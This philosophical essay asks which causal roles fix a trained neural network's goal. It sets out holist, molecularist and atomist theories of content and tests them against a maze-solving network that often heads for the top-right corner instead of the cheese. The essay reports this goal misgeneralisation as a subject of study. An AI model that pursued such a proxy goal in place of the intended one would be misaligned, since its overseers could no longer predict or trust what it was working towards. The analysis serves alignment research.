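# Which causal roles fix a neural network's goal: holist, molecularist and atomist answers

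## The question and the three answers

Neural networks can behave as if they had goals. A network that steers a figure through mazes may keep heading for the same kind of spot, and a language model that writes code may work through the steps of a task in order. Researchers often explain such behaviour by supposing that some state inside the network is a goal. Any such state has many causes and effects. Some of them presumably make it the goal it is, while others could change without changing the goal. Telling the two apart is a problem about content, or what a state is about. Philosophers of language and mind have long argued over the general form of this problem. Holists hold that all of a state's relations to other states help determine its content, and molecularists hold that only some do. Atomists hold that none do, because content comes from a relation to the world.

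A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Activations change with each input, but the weights stay fixed while the network runs. Training sets the weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network, scores what it does, and shifts each weight slightly in a direction that should raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the results of the network's actions. Nobody writes a goal into the weights by hand, so if the network has one, someone has to find it and work out its content.

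The vehicle of a content is the physical state that carries it, such as a pattern of activations or a set of weights. The goal content is the state of affairs that the system aims to bring about. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines talk about representation, similarly defines a representation as an agent's internal state that has content. It treats the activations of a network's hidden units as a typical internal state, which may or may not have content.

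### The maze network

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a navigation task in which a location could stand in for the thing an agent should find, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the task with a mouse, a maze and cheese in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a series of networks, each with the cheese confined to a square region of a different size in the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then closely studied the network trained with the five-by-five region in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

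That network has 3.5 million parameters (mostly weights) and 15 convolutional layers, a design suited to images. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze and assigns probabilities to moving in each of four directions and to staying still. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. An episode ended with a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese.

In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, and in a few it reached neither. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent can still navigate well but uses that skill to reach the wrong place. Networks trained with a larger cheese region did better on this test, but they kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

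Mini and colleagues asked whether anything about a maze predicts where the mouse will go. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part ways. They also dropped the mazes that happened to have cheese in the old training region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a forecaster who always guesses "cheese" is right that often. A statistical model with three distances as its inputs was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back from its fitting. The distances were these:

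- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the path;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese. The full model, which uses all three distances, mispredicts more than one maze in six. The distance to the corner contributes most to its accuracy. Without that distance, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, since the mouse has to walk around walls and gains nothing from cheese that is close only in a straight line. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing the cheese close by triggers the mouse's pursuit of it. They are more cautious about this distance than about the number of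 steps, and it has no weight in three of the sister networks.

### Goalhood, content and evidence

Someone who asks whether this network "wants the cheese" may be asking what makes a state a goal, what makes it a goal of reaching cheese, or how anyone could tell that the network has it. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Goalhood is the property of being a goal, as opposed to a belief or a reflex. Block (1998), in *Holism*, distinguishes it from content with a lottery example. The belief that one will win and the desire that one will win have the same content but play different roles, since only one of them leads to test-driving a Ferrari. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the distinction between belief and desire to AI systems, with goals in place of desires and models of the world in place of beliefs. The distinction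 matters for the maze because a state that varies with the position of the cheese could belong to the network's map of the maze and have nothing to do with where the mouse is trying to go.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose a test for goals in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They count a state as a goal if it forms before the action starts, can be achieved by different means in different surroundings, and lasts while the action runs. In a language model that writes code, they located 122 attention heads (components that move information from earlier text to later text) whose output encodes the next step of a task. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. This is good evidence that the state guides action without dictating the exact words. But the test does not supply a theory of content. A state for "check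 for palindromes" and a state for "count the even numbers" could both pass, and the criteria do not explain why either has the content it has.

A goal's content is harder to determine, because any description of a goal can be made more specific. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse like this one is after that piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether its real goal is to stave off hunger. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal described by n propositions from one described by the same n propositions plus one more.

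As for evidence, Langosco and colleagues offer an explicit procedure, which uses behaviour alone. It compares two explanations of an observed path τ. On the "agent" explanation, something that pursues a reward function R produced the path. On the "device" explanation, a fixed rule that optimises nothing did. Given prior probabilities η(R) for the possible reward functions, the agent explanation gives the path the probability

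p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

and a corresponding sum over fixed rules gives p_dev(τ). If p_agt is larger on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. The same ingredients then rank the candidate goals, since the probability of R given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). In a small grid world the procedure gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was at work, both for a policy that reached its target wherever it was and for one that went to the target's old location. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere scored 0.0674.

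So the comparison of agent with device bears on whether the network has a goal, and the ranking bears on what the goal is. But the ranking covers only the goals that someone has listed. In the grid world each listed goal was a single square, so the list didn't distinguish "reach this square" from "reach the thing on this square". Langosco and colleagues themselves say that a useful prior is hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments. Rajcic and Søgaard draw the harsher conclusion that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, and never an objective property of the system.

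Even a perfect procedure for identifying a network's goal would not settle what makes a state that goal. Similarly, a rash is evidence of measles, but infection with the virus is what makes an illness measles. The holist, the molecularist and the atomist disagree about which facts about a state make it a goal of reaching cheese.

### The three answers, stated exactly

The causal role of a state is the whole pattern of its actual and possible causes and effects, inside the network and outside it. Much of this pattern has nothing to do with content. In Block's example, a depressing thought lowers someone's immunity. Similarly, a pattern of activations makes a chip draw power. The inferential role is the part of the causal role that consists of transitions between contentful states. *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* (Yen 2017) distinguishes two kinds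 of relation that linguistic expressions have. An inward relation holds between expressions in the same language, and an outward relation between an expression and something outside language. In a network, an inward relation links a state to other states, and an outward relation links it to something in the world or in the network's training history.

A role is constitutive if the state must have it to have its content, and incidental if the state could lose it without a change of content. Suppose a state in the maze network steers the mouse towards cheese and also makes the no-move action slightly less likely. If only the effect on the no-move action disappeared, most people would probably say that the goal was the same and call that effect incidental. The theories differ on whether this judgment is justified.

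Let R now be the set of all the state's inward relations, and let C be the subset of R whose members are constitutive.

- **Holism:** C = R. Every inward relation is constitutive.
- **Molecularism:** C is a non-empty proper part of R. Some inward relations are constitutive and others are incidental.
- **Atomism:** C is empty. No inward relation is constitutive, and an outward relation fixes the content.

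The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates molecularism with "kill", whose meaning depends on "cause" and "die" and little else. An atomist would say that "kill" has its meaning independently of every other word. C lists only inward relations, so a molecularist can add that an outward relation also helps fix content. A holist can in principle add the same, although Yen takes holism to leave no room for further determinants.

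The word "determines" can mislead here. In an example that Yen borrows, exams, quizzes and attendance determine a student's final grade, yet all of them can change while the grade stays the same. Content might likewise depend on every member of R and still survive many changes to R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that holism in the full sense needs the further assumption that any change in what determines a meaning also changes the meaning. The definition of a constitutive role includes that assumption, so a holist with C = R must say that the loss of any inward relation changes the goal. Someone who says only that content depends on all of R makes a weaker claim, which is not refuted if a relation changes and the goal stays the same.

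Holists often use an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for words: some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning, and if some are, all are, so all are. Atomists usually deny that any are. Molecularists accept that some are but deny that all must therefore be. Their critics reply that molecularists then need a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

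Philosophers worked out these positions for words and beliefs. Block, Yen and the Encyclopedia do not apply them to the goals of a trained network, so applying them to the maze network extends their views.

### What the mouse might be after

The simplest candidate for the network's goal is "reach the cheese". It fits the 71.4% of runs that ended there, but the rest then count as failures. "Reach the corner" fits many of the rest but does not explain most of the visits to the cheese. It could also have failed in training, because the cheese could be anywhere in a region of 25 squares and a mouse heading for the corner itself could walk past it. "Cheese if near, else corner" fits the distances best, although with exceptions.

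Training could not show whether the agent's goal was the cheese or the corner, because the cheese was always in or near the corner. Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour. When behaviour is optimal under two reward functions, an observer cannot tell from it which one the agent is following, even if different actions would be optimal under each elsewhere. More tests help up to a point. In a platform game, their agent might have learned to move right or to move to the end wall, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases the agent went through the wall and kept moving right, which is evidence against the wall being its goal.

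Each such test can distinguish only between candidate goals that would lead to different behaviour in it, and "cheese" itself covers several candidates. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred agents on coloured shapes and found that shape tends to count for more than colour. Scores that gave each object a single value predicted the agents' more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, but the resulting ranking of objects is still a summary of behaviour.

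For the maze network, even complete knowledge of where the mouse goes in every possible maze would leave at least these readings:

- The network has one goal, with the condition "if near" as part of its content.
- It has two goals, and the distance to the cheese affects which of them is active. This is closest to the view of Mini and colleagues, who write of multiple "context-dependent goals".
- It has the single goal of reaching cheese, together with something like a belief that cheese it does not register is in the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues do not propose this, but it would send the mouse to the same places.

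Distance has an effect on all of these readings, but they differ on whether that effect belongs in the goal's content, in a switch between goals, or in a belief. Mini and colleagues then edited the network's activations, which reveals more about what a given state does than watching the mouse can. Someone still has to decide which parts of the state's causal role fix the goal. A holist includes the influence of distance along with every other inward relation of the cheese-seeking state. A molecularist has to say whether it belongs to C, and why. An atomist leaves it out and asks whether the state stands in the right outward relation to cheese or to the corner. That question is awkward for this network because its training kept the two so close together.

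## Holism: every role counts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's argument for holism about words also applies to a state inside a network. Its premises are then that some of the state's relations within the network help give it its content, and that if some do, all do.

Cases in which two thoughts about the same thing lead to different behaviour support the first premise. Suppose a man longs to meet a novelist and avoids his neighbour, unaware that she is that novelist. Both attitudes concern the same woman, so his relation to her cannot explain why they differ in content, but their links to his other beliefs can. An atomist may reply that such links help make a state a goal without determining what it is a goal of. A state of the maze network must combine with information about the maze and produce movement to be a goal at all, but something else may make it a goal of reaching cheese.

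The second premise is appealing partly because inferences spread from word to word. In the Encyclopedia's example, "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and similar chains join every word to every other. These chains show only that words are connected, so to reach the premise, holists add that nobody has found a principled way to separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from the rest. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore trace this difficulty to the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Block calls the step from "no principled line" to "all of them" fallacious. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man needs to avoid being bald, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, a blurred line between constitutive and incidental roles could still leave clear cases on both sides.

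### Defining a goal together with beliefs and plans

Functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, is another route to holism. Block introduces it with the example of physics students, who learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems, because nobody can define these terms one at a time in words the students already understand.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the philosopher David Lewis showed how to define such terms all at once. In his example, a detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and handed over a lead pipe, and so on. The guests have never heard these names and the detective does not explain them, so the story gives all three their meaning together. If it is true of Plum, Peacock and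 Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

In general, write a theory as one long sentence T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are its new terms and every other word is already familiar. Replace the new terms with variables to get T[x₁, …, xₙ]. The definition is then

(t₁, …, tₙ) = the one series of things (x₁, …, xₙ) that satisfies T[x₁, …, xₙ].

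Although each role is specified in terms of the others, the definition is not circular, because it uses only familiar words and variables. Lewis applies the method to the mind by collecting everyday platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another. A mental state is whatever occupies its place in that network of causes.

Lewis wrote about human psychology, so a version for the maze network is an extension of his method. A toy theory might have three new terms, for a goal g, a map m and a plan p:

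- m varies with the position of the cheese in the image;
- g and m together cause p;
- p causes steps along the route to the position that m indicates.

If only one set of three states in the network fits all the clauses, those states are its goal (g), map (m) and plan (p). Since g's role is defined in terms of m and p, changing the clause about how p causes steps also changes the definition of g.

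How holistic this is depends on the size of the theory. Lewis includes only platitudes that everyone knows, which leave out most of what is peculiar to one person's mind. A theory of the whole mind would have to include every difference that can matter mentally. In Block's example, two people are in pain, and one says "darn" while the other says "damn". This difference can matter because someone may have a policy of saying one and not the other. If a theory of the whole mind defines pain, the two people have different pains. Their desires to avoid pain also differ, as do any beliefs that interact with those desires.

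Lewis also allows the story to contain errors. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, no three people fit his story exactly, but the names still refer to the three who come closest. Block describes a later version of this idea, in which a state needs to fit only most of its role. If three inferences A, B and C are closely linked to the meaning of "if", then "if" is whatever satisfies A and B, or A and C, or B and C. With ten inferences and a threshold of six, 386 combinations would qualify. Block warns that more than one thing may then fit the definition.

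Under such a rule, a state could lose any one of its ten roles and keep its content, so none of the ten meets the definition of a constitutive role. Yet the rule is not atomism, because the ten roles together determine the content without needing any outward relation. Joint definition therefore supports the claim that a goal depends on the beliefs and plans around it, but doesn't show that every change to them produces a new goal.

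### From dependence to instability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refuting both atomism and molecularism would not show that every change in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. The function from determinants to meanings would also have to be one-to-one.

Many functions, including the course grade, are not like that. The net force on a body is its mass times its acceleration, so 2 kilograms at 6 metres per second squared gives the same 12 newtons as 3 kilograms at 4. When the mass of an accelerating body changes, the force stays the same only if the acceleration changes to compensate. A grade, however, can stay the same when only one of its inputs changes. If content were like force, losing a single role would still alter the goal, so a holist who wants goals to survive small losses needs content to be more like a grade.

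In *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, Henry Jackman (1999) defends holism by arguing that the usual objections to it concern instability. He argues that a "moderate" holist can reject instability and still hold that content depends on all of a person's beliefs.

In the later *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, Jackman distinguishes four things philosophers may mean when they tie a term's meaning to its conceptual role, roughly its inferential role. They may mean that the term has its meaning because of its role, that its meaning cannot vary unless its role varies, that its role determines or constitutes its meaning, or that its meaning is its role. He argues that only the last claim requires a one-to-one function from roles to meanings.

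The same distinction helps answer an objection that Fodor and Lepore consider decisive. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow", so the inferential role of the phrase doesn't seem to come from the roles of its parts. Jackman replies that the objection counts only against identifying meaning with role. A role could still help determine a meaning that combines with others in the ordinary way.

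Jackman's own proposal combines holism about what fixes content with atomism about the content itself. He uses Robert Stalnaker's distinction between descriptive semantics, the study of what a language's words mean, and foundational semantics, the study of what gives them those meanings. In descriptive semantics he agrees with the atomist that "cow" applies to cows and "brown" to brown things. In foundational semantics he follows Donald Davidson, for whom the right interpretation is roughly the one that makes most of a speaker's commitments true. An interpreter therefore has to choose all the meanings together. If the speaker believes that nothing is both brown and ochre, for example, what counts as ochre affects what counts as brown. Lewis held a related view. As Stalnaker (2004) describes it in *Lewis on Intentionality*, the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the one that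 comes closest to making it true.

Jackman's proposal is about words and beliefs, and would need a change to cover goals. Goals are neither true nor false, so an interpreter would need a standard other than truth, such as how much of the network's activity makes sense as the pursuit of the goals assigned to it. By that standard, a state that steers the mouse towards cheese would keep its content if it lost its slight effect on the no-move action, because the best overall interpretation would stay the same. But where two interpretations are nearly tied, a small change could alter which one is best. This may be true of the maze network, because a cheese goal and a corner goal each explain only part of where the mouse goes.

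### What strict holism does to goals

A holist who insists that every inward relation is constitutive has to accept that meanings are unstable. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone who stops believing that dogs are good pets changes what she means by "dog" and "pet", so there is no single proposition that she once accepted and now rejects. Nor can two people disagree about a proposition, since they would mean different things by the sentence in dispute.

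Kirk Ludwig's *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* (1993) defines a strict content holism that covers desires as well as beliefs. On this view, a person has many thoughts of each kind, and the content of each depends on the content of every other thought of that kind. Someone who acquires one new desire therefore keeps none of the old ones. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held this view, though he thinks critics of holism often have something like it in mind.

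Neither Ludwig nor the Encyclopedia works out what holism implies for a trained network. Suppose further training teaches the maze network a shortcut. Most people would say that it has learned something about mazes and is still after the cheese. A strict holist has to say that its goal has a new content, because the goal now leads to different plans. Every weight update that altered one of the goal's inward relations would have replaced the goal in the same way. Two networks that always went to the cheese would not share a goal if they differed anywhere in how they planned their routes. On this view, running a finished network does not change its goal, because its weights are fixed and so the possible causes and effects of its states stay the same from one maze to the next.

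Fodor and Lepore object that holism also rules out psychological laws, since no two people would ever share a belief or desire that a law could cover. Block answers that a law can generalise over all goals without naming any. His example is that for any action a and any goal g, someone who wants g and believes that a is required for g will try to do a. Such a law can be true even if no goal ever occurs twice. Block compares holistic mental states to the total state of a computer, including every register and disk cell. That state also rarely recurs, yet exact laws govern how it changes. Block's reply defends psychological laws, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether a network still has the goal it had last week.

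Ludwig thinks strict holism is incoherent as well as implausible. He argues that two beliefs normally count as different only if a person could have one without the other. Strict holism makes that impossible, since a change in any belief changes all of them. By that test the person has only one belief, although strict holism requires many. The same reasoning applies to desires, so a mouse with a cheese goal and a corner goal would have only one goal.

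A strict holist might try to count goals by counting their vehicles, which in a network are physically distinct patterns. Ludwig rejects a similar reply about the syntax of mental states, arguing that purely physical differences have no conceptual tie to differences between thoughts, and that functional differences lead back to the ordinary test. His argument depends heavily on that test. A strict holist could point out that a magnet has two poles although neither can exist without the other, and ask why attitudes should be different. The argument also does not affect a holist like Jackman, who allows content to stay the same while other states change.

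### Graded holism

Other holists accept that content always changes but deny that this matters much. They replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, a proposal Block credits to Gilbert Harman and his own earlier work. Block compares this to replacing plain belief with degrees of belief. Someone can be 99% confident in each of a hundred independent claims and only about 37% confident that all of them are true. If she could only believe or disbelieve a claim, she would seem to contradict herself, but degrees of belief remove the problem. Similarly, someone who changes her mind about one claim about dogs would now mean something very similar, but not identical, by "dog". Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of this similarity are or how they relate to one another.

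A calculation with invented numbers shows how graded holism might work for a goal. Give each inward relation a strength and list the strengths as a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For strengths that are never negative, the result runs from 0, when the vectors have no role in common, to 1, when they have the same roles in the same proportions. Halving every strength leaves the similarity at 1. That suits content, since a weaker desire for cheese is still a desire for cheese.

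Take ten roles of strength 1 and delete one. The products add up to 9, and the lengths of the vectors are √10 and 3, so the similarity is 9 / (3√10), or 0.95. When an edit deletes some roles and leaves the others alone, the formula reduces to the square root of the share of squared strength that remains. The results for equal and unequal strengths are:

| Roles before | Roles deleted | Similarity |
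|---|---|---|
| Ten of strength 1 | One | √(9/10) = 0.95 |
| One of strength 3, nine of strength 1 | One weak role | √(17/18) = 0.97 |
| One of strength 3, nine of strength 1 | The strong role | √(9/18) = 0.71 |
| One of strength 3, nine of strength 1 | All nine weak roles | √(9/18) = 0.71 |

When roles differ in strength, graded holism comes close to molecularism in practice. A molecularist might call the strong role constitutive and the weak ones incidental, and would then agree that losing the strong role matters far more than losing any one of the others. But the two views differ when small losses add up, because the graded holist holds that losing all nine weak roles changes the goal as much as losing the strong one does, while the molecularist holds that it leaves the goal unchanged.

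The strengths also need a justification. A very low strength makes a role almost incidental, so a graded holist who chooses the strengths is deciding much the same question as a molecularist who chooses which roles count. The holist could instead measure the strengths, for instance by how much a change in the state alters each state it affects. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but the holist would still have to explain why a large effect on other states makes a role important for content.

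### Does similarity need identical parts?

The calculation matches each role before the deletion with the same role afterwards. Fodor and Lepore deny that a holist is entitled to do this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband and wife mean similar things by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. To share those beliefs, they must mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", and a strict holist says they don't. So two contents could be similar only if some other contents were identical. For a goal, one role might be "combines with the map of the maze". If losing a different role has also changed the content of the map, it is unclear why combining with the changed map should count as the same role.

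This problem may be avoidable within a single network, though Fodor and Lepore do not discuss this possibility. One can identify each role by its vehicle, as the influence of one pattern of activations on another, without saying what either pattern means. The network has the same units before and after an edit, so the entries of the two vectors match up. Two separately trained networks have no common list of units, so their entries cannot be matched in this way.

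Fodor and Lepore developed their objection against the philosopher Paul Churchland, who described patterns of neural activity as points in a space with many dimensions and took nearby points to have similar contents. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, report three difficulties raised in the dispute. First, any two things are similar in some respect, so a theory needs to specify which respect counts. Distance in the space settles this, but only once someone has chosen the dimensions. Second, Fodor and Lepore imagined dimensions with meanings of their own, such as blueness, and asked what made those properties basic. Third, distances within one space do not show how to compare it with a space that has a different number of dimensions.

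Churchland replied in 1998 with a mathematical measure of similarity between spaces of different dimensionality. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell developed a measure of this kind in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They gave the same inputs to different networks, measured the distance between every pair of resulting activation patterns within each network, and compared these distances across networks. Networks trained on the same classification task had similar arrangements of activation patterns, even when they encoded their inputs differently and had different numbers of hidden units.

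For example, suppose one network places cheese and corner at a distance of 2, cheese and wall at 4, and corner and wall at 5. A larger network places the same pairs at distances of 4, 8 and 10. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, even though no unit in one network corresponds to any unit in the other.

This method meets the demand for a measure that doesn't assume identical contents. But the inputs must still be identical, because the comparison depends on knowing which point in each network is the response to cheese. So Fodor and Lepore are right that the comparison needs common elements, but these need not be contents. The holist must now rely partly on an outward relation, from each pattern to the input that caused it. The method also compares how networks represent things, and two networks that represent cheese similarly may still have different goals.

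### Instability in two language models

Grindrod and colleagues tested how much a holistic system of meanings changes when someone adds to it, using models that represent each word as a point in a space, based on the words it appears with. They distinguish absolute instability, in which a word's point moves within the space, from differential instability, in which its distances to other words change. They argue that only differential instability matters for meaning. Rotating the whole space, for example, moves every point but preserves the angles and straight-line distances between words.

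Grindrod and colleagues' first model counted how often each word in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* appeared within ten places of every other word. The novel has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. They then added Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a story of just under 1,500 words, and repeated the count.

"Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and 3 times in the story. After the story was added, its similarity to its closest neighbour, "understand", went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and 5 times in the story, which is set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table", and none of the original nine remained on the list.

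The second model was a small neural network that learned to predict a missing word from the words around it. Grindrod and colleagues trained one version on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words) and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 15% more text. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that "tend" and "allows" swapped places. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the Encyclopedia, changed more but kept seven of its ten neighbours. This kind of training starts from random weights, so two versions would differ somewhat even if trained on identical texts. Without a repeat run on the same texts, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the Encyclopedia.

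Researchers disagree about whether this second model is holistic. Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, classes the model's design as implicitly atomist because each training step holds the missing word fixed and adjusts the words around it. Grindrod and colleagues call such models holistic because a word's final position depends on which other words it appears with.

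Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. The results support graded holism, since they show that most small additions make little difference even in a system where everything depends on everything else. They do not show that meaning stays exactly the same, because even for "know" the similarities to other words shifted slightly, and so its differential position changed too. Only the order of its neighbours, a coarser measure, stayed fixed.

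The experiment also leaves open how similar two meanings have to be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that success may come in degrees, or that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. They limit their defence to communication and accept that instability may still be a problem for generalisations about mental states. Goals are among those mental states. A graded holist could look for a similar threshold by checking when changes in a goal's roles start to change what the network pursues, but the result would depend on which differences in behaviour count as pursuing something else.

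## Atomism: only a relation to the world counts

An atomist needs no such threshold, because changing a goal's relations to other states cannot change its content. If the maze network learns a shortcut, its cheese-seeking state still has the same relation to cheese and so keeps its content. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore describe the idea that "dog" means dog, and not proton, because of some relation between the word and the animal. That relation cannot itself be one of meaning, or it would explain nothing. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) describe Fodor's later view that content is only a causal or lawlike relation to the world.

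Goals pose a further difficulty because they are about things that have not happened yet, such as the mouse arriving at the cheese. Cheese in front of the mouse can cause a belief about cheese, but an event cannot cause anything before it occurs. The atomist can say that the goal contains a representation of cheese, which gets its content the same way it would in a belief. Alternatively, the goal's content may come from what the state brings about, or from what it brought about in training. Fodor's theory suits the first approach, while Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea take versions of the second. None of them discusses the maze network.

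### Causes and the disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces recent interest in the idea to Dennis Stampe, who wrote in 1977 about photographs of identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin Trudy, so resemblance cannot make it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of Judy because she helped to cause it.

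A mental state usually has many causes, however. Dogs may cause a certain state, but so may a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" If all of these causes determine what the state means, it means "dog or fox or …", and someone who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

The maze network has a version of this problem. Suppose one of its states responds to cheese and also to the top-right corner, and the mouse heads for whatever activates that state. If the state represents cheese, going to the corner when it has no cheese is an error, but if the state represents "cheese or corner", it is a success.

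One proposed solution counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions. For a trained network, the obvious normal conditions are those of its training. But during training the cheese was always in or near the corner, so this restriction removes the cases that would separate the cheese from the corner. Fodor raised the related objection that if, under normal conditions, a state responds only to dogs, it might mean "dog seen under normal conditions" and not "dog". The state in the network might likewise mean "cheese in the top-right region".

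### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that foxes activate the dog state only because dogs do. On his theory, a state S means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything other than an X causes S, its power to do so depends on the power of Xs to cause S, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of what came first.

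By this test, the state means "dog". If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, because foxes cause it only when people mistake them for dogs. But if foxes stopped causing it, perhaps because people got better at telling the two apart, dogs would still cause it.

The third condition matters for the maze because the corner's influence on the mouse depends on the cheese's in a way that is historical. The mouse heads for the corner only because the cheese used to be there. The Encyclopedia uses Pavlov's dogs to explain why Fodor excludes this kind of dependence. The dogs salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but salivation does not mean "food".

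We therefore need to ask whether, in the finished network, the corner would stop affecting the state if cheese did. If the two work through separate weights, neither link depends on the other. The second condition then rules out both "cheese" and "corner", which leaves "cheese or corner", the sort of answer the theory was meant to avoid.

Look-alikes also violate the second condition, because the dependence between them is symmetric. When nobody could yet distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, neither could have activated a person's "jade" state unless the other could. The same holds for real cheese in the maze and a worthless object that the game draws with identical pixels.

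Pixels raise a further problem, which Fodor discusses for the senses. The cheese affects the network only through a pattern in the image. If a programmer changed how the game draws cheese, cheese would no longer activate the state, but the old pattern still would. If the pattern lost its effect, cheese would lose its effect too. By Fodor's test, the state represents the pattern, not the cheese. The real network is more complicated, because cheese in different places produces different patterns. The network may respond to many of them, with no single causal link on which all the others depend.

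Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain event, whether or not dogs could. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in neural networks by writing values directly into the activations. This would work even if cheese had no effect, so the second condition fails for any state edited this way. Fodor could exclude such interventions, but he would need a reason that did not already assume what the state represents.

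### What reinforces behaviour

Dretske looks for the relation in learning. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his account with a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. From the start, a state of the rat's brain correlates with the light, or "indicates" it, but does not make the rat press the lever. With training, the state comes to cause lever-pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

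He relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Suppose a thermostat opens a friend's garage door on a hot day. The heat explains why the door opens now, but not why someone connected the thermostat to the door rather than to the furnace. Similarly, the light explains why the rat presses the lever now, while the rat's training explains why the light has that effect.

Dretske explains desires in terms of reward, as Kirk Ludwig describes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993). If a movement made in the presence of an indicator produces a result R, the link between the indicator and the movement may grow stronger. Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for R with the tendency for the link to strengthen in this way.

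For the maze network, R seems to be reaching the cheese, because the network was rewarded for that and never for reaching an empty corner. But each rewarded event was also an arrival at cheese in the top-right region, and the end of an episode. Dretske needs to say which of these descriptions explains why the connections grew stronger.

If the answer is "reaching the cheese", then every network trained with this reward has the goal of reaching cheese, even one that always walks to the corner. On this view, the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' example of goal misgeneralisation has the right goal but fails to achieve it, perhaps because of something like a false belief about where the cheese is. This description is coherent, but it makes the goal a poor guide to where the mouse will go.

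It is also unclear what has the desire. The training algorithm that strengthened the connections no longer runs, and a finished network with fixed weights has no tendency to form new links, so on this account it has no pure desires of its own. Dretske could treat the network and the algorithm together as the learner, or he could say that a past tendency is enough, which would make the goal depend on history.

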